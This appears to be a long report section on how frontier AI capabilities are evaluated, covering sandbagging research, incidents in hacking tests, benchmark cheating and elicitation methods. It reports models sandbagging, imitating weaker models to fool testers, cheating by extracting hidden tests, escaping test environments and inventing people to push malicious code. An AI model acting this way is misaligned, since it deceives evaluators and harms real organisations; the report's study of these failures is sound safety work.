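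Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that fine-tuning has less to bring out. OpenAI filtered the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data was not cut this way. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering worked better in open-weight protein models, which process biological sequences rather than ordinary text. Filtering was effective and selective in these models, but its effects might not survive fine-tuning.

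AISI has also compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In a joint assessment with CAISI, it found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, was behind the leading US closed models. These comparisons provide less evidence than OpenAI's study about what a determined attacker could achieve, because AISI does not present them as worst-case fine-tuning studies. But they suggest that a skill protected by safeguards in a closed model may be available within about half a year in a model whose safeguards users can remove.

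### Models that hide what they can do

A model might sandbag to pursue a goal of its own, but a developer could also cause sandbagging by accident or deliberately train a model to do it to deceive evaluators. Taylor and colleagues note that leading models already have many of the necessary abilities. These models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and they can imitate a weaker system.

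To find out whether testers can detect sandbagging, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. One way to make them is password-locking, which means training a model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a certain string of text, the password. If the model gets 90% of questions right with the password and 30% without it, the 60-point difference is hidden ability. Testers without the password then try to recover that ability, and the researchers can check how close they came to the 90% score.

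Training a password-locked model on a few correct answers usually restores the hidden ability. One correct answer can't teach a model chemistry, so if training on it raises the model's scores across a whole chemistry test, the model must already have had the knowledge. Password-locking leaves the knowledge in the weights and adds a rule about when to use it. A correct answer to a question without the password contradicts that rule. Because the same rule governs every question, training on that one answer can change how the model answers the others.

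Taylor and colleagues, at AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this in a contest between two teams. In the main game, a red team of three or four people built five models. Two were password-locked. The other three were honest, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

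The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. It then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers per test, written by a stronger model. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the three it would have got right by calling every model honest.

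The red team did best when it trained a sandbagger to copy the outputs of a real, weaker model. The sandbagger's wrong answers then looked like those of a model that couldn't answer correctly, as in Mahran's argument about perfect imitation. Probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in the activations, worked better than reading the answers. They correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but honest models' double negatives also triggered them.

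Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored every sandbagger to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the blue team couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. That matters less for a release decision, because the tester mainly needs to know what the model can do. A score measured after training shows this whether the earlier score was low because of sandbagging or for another reason.

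The correct answer had to come from the test on which the model was sandbagging. Correct answers from tests on which it was already doing its best did not help, and neither did training it not to refuse. This is a serious restriction when testing for dangerous capabilities. In the game, a stronger model supplied the answers, but the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so experts would have to write the answers. That is easy for a quiz question but much harder for a network attack that takes dozens of hours. Outside testers may not be able to train the model at all. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often let them only send requests and read the replies.

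Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag because of goals they have developed or reasoning they do during the test. Such a model might resist the training, but it might also be easier to catch if it writes its plans in reasoning that testers can read. The study covers only ten models across a practice game and the main game, one blue team, and tests with clear right answers, so it doesn't show how often either approach would work in general.

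### Editing activations instead of training

Until recently, training seemed to be the only reliable way to elicit these models' hidden capabilities. An earlier study, *The Elicitation Game*, found that fine-tuning worked but steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, did not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) argues that steering failed because researchers used the wrong operation.

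They record the activations when a model answers honestly and when it sandbags, and find the direction in which the two sets differ. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount in that direction. Le and colleagues instead replace whatever value the model has along it with the honest value,

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v.

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), and t* is the value along v when the model answers honestly. The middle term removes the current value along v, and the last term replaces it with t*. The rest of h stays the same, so the edit contains no information about the answer to the question.

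In one small model, the value was −28 when the lock was closed and +68 when it was open. As Le and colleagues raised the value between these two points, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way, where it jumped and then levelled off. The lock therefore works like a switch with a threshold. Setting the value to zero is not enough to open it, because zero is only 29% of the way. Adding a fixed amount may also leave the value below the threshold, which explains why steering had seemed not to work.

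The method recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models, about the same as fine-tuning. It did not change the weights, and two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. It also worked on a model that had learned through reinforcement learning, without any password, to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. That model answered 85% of questions correctly normally and 4% when the prompt contained such a cue, and the method recovered 99% of the difference.

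The single direction supports the explanation of why a few correct answers have such a large effect. A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. This result differs from the auditing game, where correct answers from other tests did not help, because Le and colleagues' models were sandbagging on both subjects. The models in the game were already answering the other tests as well as they could, so training on those answers did not require any change to the rule.

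The method has several limits. A direction that unlocks a password-locked model does not unlock one that is following an instruction to answer badly, so a tester would need some idea of how the sandbagging arose. The tester also needs examples of the model answering honestly, which the password provides for a password-locked model, but a model that was really sandbagging would have no password. On one of the models from the earlier study, the edit recovered only 44% of the difference. It failed completely when Le and colleagues combined the lock with circuit-breaking, a safety technique that disrupts a model's activations again each time it produces a token. Like training, the method also requires access to the inside of the model.

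### What safer testing costs

Switching off safeguards and giving agents realistic tools makes a test more informative, but also more dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It turned off the developers' classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

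Other tests went wrong because the test environment was not sealed as it should have been. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, provided by Irregular, left them connected. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case at Irregular, in which a target's made-up name happened to match a real website and the model attacked it. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

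AISI stopped its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing at the end of September. The conditions it had set itself were tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these exercises. Anthropic has turned off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI has done the same when training its most advanced models, which now use a stored copy of the web.

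Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the 499 signatories of an open letter asking organisations to disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default (InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026)). Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain it. It also recommends limited permissions and emergency shutdown procedures that operators have tested in advance.

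The evaluators acknowledge a trade-off between restricting agents and testing them realistically. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and now wants controls that "preserve the realism these evaluations need while constraining them appropriately". OpenAI also says it wants to keep the value of rigorous independent testing. Neither reports how much the new restrictions change scores. An agent without internet access may fail because it can't download a program or look up a manual, which any user's agent could do. Testers can install likely tools in advance, but they have to guess what the agent will need. Restrictions can also make scores more accurate by stopping agents from copying answers from the internet, as Kimi K3 did after getting around the limits of one test environment. To measure the overall effect, testers would have to run the same tasks with and without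 internet access, but they are now trying to avoid runs with access.

Simulated networks also differ from real ones for reasons unrelated to internet access. Zero Energy imitates a well-protected company, and both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research systems in every completed run. But AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, removing a protection that a real company might have. The network also had no cloud login services, although most organisations now use them. A real network would therefore have some defences and some possible ways in that the test left out.

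## When tests overstate what users achieve

A model can also do well in a test but be much less useful to its users than the result suggested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. The term covers errors in both directions. More than 100 independent experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

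The paper finds that tests often overstate how useful models are. Models can answer some multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts, and they may have seen the questions in training, which most developers neither track nor disclose. In one study the paper cites, models fine-tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

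Bengio and colleagues worry more that tests will miss dangerous capabilities than that they will overstate them. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get past a model's safeguards. Tests could therefore fail to detect dangerous capabilities in the same models whose usefulness they exaggerate.

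### A laboratory trial with novices

Leading models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much such models help untrained people in a real laboratory. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

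Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the difference would have been statistically significant only 36% of the time in a trial of this size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

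Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it, although the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new AI models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The trial makes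 a very large effect from those models less likely, but it does not show that the developers were wrong to add the safeguards.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the benefit was so much smaller than one might expect from the benchmark scores. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but chose the right materials no more often than the internet group.

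The participants may also have used the models badly. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have examined a photo of their work. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

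Both explanations apply less to skilled users. A trained biologist can reject a wrong answer and ask a better question, and Hong and colleagues point to other work in which AI did speed up trained researchers. The trial included no skilled users. It also tested models that are now more than a year old, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with better tools built around the models. But participants did not have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, which made the work easier than it would be in reality.

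### Work that passes a test but not a review

Skilled people can also get less from a model than its scores suggest. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed it sped them up. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that models of the time could already fix 40% to 52% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of SWE-bench repair tasks.

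METR wanted to know how many of those fixes a real project would accept. SWE-bench grades a fix automatically by running tests on the repaired program. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 fixes by five models and 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

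The maintainers approved only 68% of these human fixes, so part of any rejection rate reflects differences in taste. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. Even after adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

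Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. The models had only one try, whereas a human programmer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks that better prompting and elicitation could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found signs that the gap was growing over time, but the trend mostly disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available when they were released.

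The 24-point gap would be too large a correction for a test of hacking skill. An exploit that works is useful to an attacker even if it breaks a project's style guide. The fixes that failed to solve the problem are more relevant, because they show that an automatic grader can accept code that doesn't work.

Records from real projects are harder to interpret. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted 83% of the changes proposed by OpenAI's Codex, about two-thirds of those from Cursor and Claude, and 45% of those from Copilot. However, the agents did not all work on the same tasks, and people may have improved the code before accepting it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 proposed changes by hand and concluded that acceptance alone is not enough to judge an agent. A project may also reject a change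 for reasons unrelated to its quality.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) shows a further problem with comparing agents to human programmers, which is that human authors are often allowed to add their own changes without anyone's approval. In one matched set of performance fixes, projects adopted 79% of the human fixes and 40% of the agents'. In the study's larger sample, when the researchers counted only changes that someone other than the author had added, the rates were about level, at 39% for agents and 35% for humans. Reviewers still approved human changes more often (53%, compared with 35% for agents). Some agent changes may never have had a human reviewer, since in one project an AI tool's comment was the only outside response to 162 of 283 agent changes.

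### Networks without defenders

Hacking tests can be unrealistically easy because no one is defending the target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model had completed the simulated attack on a company, but warned that the test networks had no active defenders or defensive tools. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

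Even a small chance of detection at each step can greatly reduce the success rate of a long attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps carries a 5% chance that a defender notices and ends the attack. The chance of completing all of them unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19%. A model that completes the undefended version in 6 of 10 attempts would then succeed about 12% of the time. With a 1% chance of detection per step, it would succeed about 43% of the time. Real detection rates vary from company to company, and a careful attacker can lower them, so no single correction to the test result would suit every target.

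Defenders also make repeated attempts less useful. In a test, each attempt starts on a fresh copy of the network, but a real company that notices one attack may repair the flaw and watch for the next.

AISI planned to build networks with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the better-protected Zero Energy network, so missing defences are now a much weaker reason to discount the newest models' scores than they were for Mythos Preview in April.

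### Cheating and leaked answers

Some test scores are too high because the model found the answer instead of working it out. NIST reports that Scale AI, an evaluation company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, agents searched the project's history and found information from after the fault had been fixed. A model working on a user's new problem has no such answer to find. In some of McFadyen and colleagues' tests, feedback on whether an answer was right also raised scores, and users often lack that feedback.

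Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating by making "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. NIST argues that whether the model knew it was breaking a rule does not matter for measurement. If the evaluator did not intend that kind of solution, the score may not measure the intended skill. Such solutions also make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

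Cheating can make a time horizon almost impossible to estimate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another task, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends on how METR treats attempts that involve cheating.

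| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest estimate to the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

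Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a day. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its 50% horizon is shorter than a day. If the cheating attempts are left out, the rate is 50% (three of six) and the horizon is about a day. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than a day. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

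METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which could have solved some of the tasks honestly if there had been no loophole. Counting cheating as success almost certainly overestimates it, because most real work has no hidden answer to extract. The figure for honest work probably lies between the two, but the lower estimate is very uncertain and the higher one is far beyond the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

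So METR instead judged the risk from the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Successful cheating can also reveal a skill. A model that breaks into the grading software to find an answer has found and exploited a security flaw, though it has not shown that it can do the programming task. Testers who discard the attempt when measuring programming ability may still want to count it as evidence of hacking ability.

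### Why the errors do not cancel

These errors don't simply offset the ones caused by small budgets or weak software, because the two kinds affect different users. Suppose a test gives a model a 20% success rate at some dangerous task, and after release 1,000 people each try it once. For 990 of them the chance of success is zero, because they can't tell good advice from bad. The other ten are skilled and have better tools, and each has a 60% chance. The average success rate is 0.6%, so the test overstates it more than thirtyfold. But the test understates the skilled users' success rate by a factor of three, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above 99.9%.

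The average is the right figure for estimating how much a model will help a typical worker. But a capability threshold for severe misuse usually depends on what the most capable users could do, and many of the reasons tests overstate results apply less to them. Experts can recognise wrong answers, programmers can tidy up code that a maintainer would reject, and attackers can choose companies with poor defences. These users are also the most likely to pay for more tokens, make many attempts and build better scaffolds, so tests are more likely to understate what they achieve.

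Tests can overstate what even skilled users achieve. An answer that leaked into the test doesn't help anyone with a new problem, and a skilled attacker may still fail against a well-defended target. Evaluators can correct for these errors directly by removing loopholes and adding defenders. Lowering the score because novices get little from a model would not make it more accurate for skilled users.

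## Estimating what a model could reach after release

To decide whether to release a model, an evaluator has to use its score in one set-up to estimate what the most capable likely users could achieve while it is available. Evaluators can improve the set-up until the easy gains run out and then add a margin for further gains, extrapolate measured performance to budgets larger than they can test, or forecast the gains from better software. They can also try to show that their own testers are stronger than any likely attacker. All of these methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check before release.

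### Fixing what is easy to fix

METR's guidelines for elicitation are meant to estimate the score a model could reach with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set for improving the set-up and a test set kept aside until the end. The model gets at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available. If it is noticeably worse than older models at basics such as using its tools in the right format, the set-up needs more work.

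The evaluator then runs the development tasks, reads the records of the failures and sorts them by how easily someone could fix them.

| Type of failure | Example | What happens on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on nearly all tasks | The software cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | The evaluator fixes it and reruns the task, repairs the run by hand, or counts it as a success |
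| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | It counts as a failure |
| Tradeoff: a fix for one task may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | The evaluator treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on the development set and counts what remains as failure |

On the development set, the evaluator fixes every spurious failure and seriously tries to fix the others. The evaluator can stop after addressing all the major causes of failure, or the five most important ones if new causes keep appearing. The model attempts the test tasks only after this work is finished. The evaluator records why each unsuccessful run failed so that an outside reviewer can check how the failures were classified.

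Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 test tasks, refuses 15, fails 5 because of a broken browser tool and fails 60 through bad reasoning. Its raw score is 20%. Counting the refusals and the broken runs as successes gives 40%, which is probably too high, since the model would have failed some of those tasks anyway. Fixing the refusals and the browser tool, then rerunning those 20 unsolved tasks, gives a better estimate but takes more time.

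METR also lists warning signs. A model that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may be running into a bug or making lucky guesses. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluator tuned the set-up too closely to the development tasks. Decisions to exclude or rerun attempts should never lower the total score, because a developer could otherwise use them to make a model look safer.

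The procedure depends on diagnosing failures correctly. METR expects an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task to recognise spurious mistakes in a model's behaviour. But a tester could easily have recorded GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble on ARC-AGI-3 as a real failure, although the harness caused it. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expects.

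### Adding a safety margin

Further work on the model may still fix the remaining failures. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) therefore adjusts the score for later improvements before comparing it with a threshold.

The protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and tasks at each further level take four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get L, and converts the sum into a time horizon in hours,

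H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model's success rates from level 0 to level 6 are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. They add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of 4^3.34 / 60, or 1.7 hours. Suppose the threshold is 3 hours and the evaluator expects later improvements to add half a level. The adjusted horizon is 4^3.84 / 60, or 3.4 hours, so the model needs the stronger safeguards even though its measured horizon was well below the threshold.

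The protocol handles random variation in the score separately. If the score's 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator either treats the model as above the threshold or reruns all the tasks until the interval lies below it. The calculation has to correct for this repeated testing, since an evaluator who keeps testing until the result is reassuring will sometimes get one by luck.

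Choosing the size of the margin is the difficult part. For rough estimates, METR pointed to its GPT-4 experiments, in which a better agent had added 8 percentage points. That margin would have been far too small for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained 25 points on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI changed the harness. A margin based on the 69 points that Naptime added for GPT-4 Turbo would put almost any model over almost any threshold.

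METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Another team can later try to beat the score, or the evaluators can compare their projection with what the model later did. Over many models, such checks would show how often margins had been large enough, but METR had no such record in 2024. A check on any one model also comes after the decision to release it.

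METR thought a substantial risk of catastrophe was unlikely for models with a horizon below one hour, even if the developer then trained a model with up to four times the compute. Leading models now have horizons of many hours, so this rule no longer applies to them.

### What official guidance adds

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also advises keeping development and test tasks separate. Its *Best Practice* document of July 2026, written for evaluators outside the AI companies, recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no items in common: two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. The document describes tuning on the items used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes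 in elicitation.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, whichever prompt it gets, and a tester tries 20 prompts and reports the best result. The best prompt will score about 63% on average, purely by luck, but would average 50% on new tasks.

Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise, though. A benchmark of 100 tasks leaves about 25 for the final score, and a result of 50% on those has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

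It also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried, how many attempts they allowed, how much reasoning effort the model used, and whether its safeguards were on. It warns that a company hosting a model may serve a degraded version, such as one compressed to run more cheaply. Evaluators can catch this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

The document is narrower than METR's guidelines. It doesn't explain how to interpret results, so it offers no method for setting a margin. It also excludes agent tests, although it says many of its practices apply to them. Much of the gain from larger budgets and better scaffolds occurs in those tests. An evaluator who follows the document's advice will have a well-documented score but no estimate of what the model could do a year later.

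For agent tests, the network refers readers to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2, a US draft that covers both language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The practices are preliminary and voluntary, and NIST asked readers which are established and which are still emerging. The draft's term for elicitation is "performance optimisation".

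The network drew on the draft for three principles of test design: results should be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles can conflict when the aim is to find the most a model can do. Giving every model the same prompt, for example, may understate what one of them can do if the prompt suits it badly. The network's answer is to keep the scoring identical but let prompts and settings vary between models when the aim is to bring out each one's best performance. It does not settle the conflict over cost, including whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice.

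### Choosing a token budget

A tester looking for a model's best performance can raise the token budget until the success rate stops rising. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget the tester can afford, they need another way to decide where to stop. Irregular has proposed using the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

AISI expects this figure to be high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, and to fall as the budget grows. It should eventually rise again, because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both found curves of this shape on difficult hacking tasks. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point on the curve to get a good estimate of capability without using more tokens than necessary.

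AISI's runs cost an average of about $10 each at 50 million tokens, while Irregular paid under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for most harder ones and nearly $100 for a few.

The token budget with the lowest cost per success can be far below the budget needed to show what a model can do. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose tokens cost $0.20 per million and every attempt uses its whole budget. A success then costs $8 on average with the small budget and $33 with the large one. If the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget between these two budgets, the lowest cost per success is about $7, at roughly 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds only 8% of the time.

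A tester who stopped there would have found the cheapest way to get a success, which is useful for judging whether attackers could afford many attempts. But an attacker who expects only one chance at a target would pay for the 30% success rate. An average over many tasks can also mislead, because a task that needs at least 20 million tokens has its lowest cost per success at a much larger budget. Cost per success is therefore better for estimating what an attack would cost than for deciding when a test is complete.

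METR's 2024 protocol recommends a budget of at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task, which can be very large for long tasks. AISI's simulated company attack, The Last Ones, would take a skilled person up to about 20 hours. For 20 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, METR's rule gives a budget of at least $4,000. Even at $60 for 50 million tokens, more than any run in AISI's study cost, $4,000 would buy over 3 billion tokens, while AISI's published comparison stopped at 100 million.

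Testers can report how the success rate changes with budget instead of choosing a single budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of agents that attack and defend computer systems, limits the money spent on each run and calculates what the success rate would have been at every lower limit. The agents don't know their budget, so they don't hurry to finish before it runs out. This also means the results don't show how well the agents would do if they could plan around a known limit.

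In a July note, METR (2026) similarly describes each agent and each human by a function s(x), the score reached after spending x. The inverse function gives the spending needed to reach a chosen score, so evaluators can compare the cost of getting the same result from an agent and from a person. METR argues that if scores keep rising steeply with spending, the measure of ability has to account for this.

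### Extending the curve to larger budgets

With a curve in hand, an evaluator can estimate performance at budgets nobody has tested. AISI says that the field may need to estimate long runs from shorter, cheaper ones in this way. For AISI's hypothetical model, the slope on a logarithmic scale is

(30 − 5) / log10(50 / 2) ≈ 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens.

If tokens became ten times cheaper, the $10 that now buys 50 million would buy 500 million. If the straight-line trend continued that far, the model would then succeed about 48% of the time, with no change to its weights or scaffold.

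The straight line may not hold. Other curves fit the same two points but give quite different predictions. An S-shaped logistic curve, which statisticians often use for success rates because it stays between 0 and 100%, gives about 66% at 500 million tokens. If the model has already reached its limit, its success rate at 500 million tokens would still be 30%. The straight line can't be right everywhere, since it drops below zero at about 1 million tokens.

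Chance adds a lot of uncertainty as well. If the 5% and the 30% each came from 20 separate attempts, the 95% interval for the extrapolated 48% would run from about 13% to 83%, even if the straight line were correct.

Gains can also slow down at large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* found this pattern in agent systems and in models of four sizes from one family. A straight line drawn through the steepest part of such a curve would predict too much improvement. However, the paper uses Elo ratings, and even if Elo gains shrink steadily, gains in success rate may not shrink in the same way.

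*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* reports that most of the improvement came in the first half of its agent's token budget. When the agent trained a small model to do school mathematics, the first half produced about 90% of the improvement, and the remaining 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. For programming, the first half added 51.8 points and the second 9.8. This pattern doesn't by itself show a sharper slowdown, because the second half of a budget is just one doubling, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale would also put most of the gain in the first half. The hard competition problems, where more tokens only refined an unsuitable strategy, are better evidence against the line.

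It is also uncertain how soon the same money will buy ten times as much work, and the available evidence conflicts. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, newer models saved many tokens on hacking tasks and far fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, and showed no clear savings on FrontierMath. A higher price per token could cancel out these savings. A better harness can also cut costs when prices stay the same, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

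The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate at which costs fall. If the cost of a given amount of work halves every year, a tenfold fall takes 3.3 years, and AISI's hypothetical model gains about 5 points a year at constant spending. If the cost falls tenfold every year, the model gains 18 points a year. Part of any fall comes from new models replacing old ones, and evaluators can test the new models directly.

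500 million tokens would cost $100 today, so a determined attacker doesn't have to wait for lower prices. When assessing severe misuse, it is more useful to extend the curve to what an attacker could afford now. Falling prices matter more for how many people could afford an attack and how often they could repeat it.

### Forecasting gains from better software

A budget curve assumes that the scaffold stays the same. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to estimate how much tools, prompts, scaffolds and other enhancements improve an existing model each year. The project, by Qally's and SaferAI, was part of SaferAI's work on measuring the risks of leading models, and was meant mainly for models whose weights have been published or stolen.

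The forecast builds on the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected. Lifland and colleagues added more examples and counted only enhancements that cost at most 10% as much as the original training and make the model at most 100 times as expensive to run. They discounted each gain to reflect an "average task". For example, they estimated that teaching a model to use a web browser gives a gain of about 20 for answering questions, but reduced this to 8 because browsing helps much less with other work.

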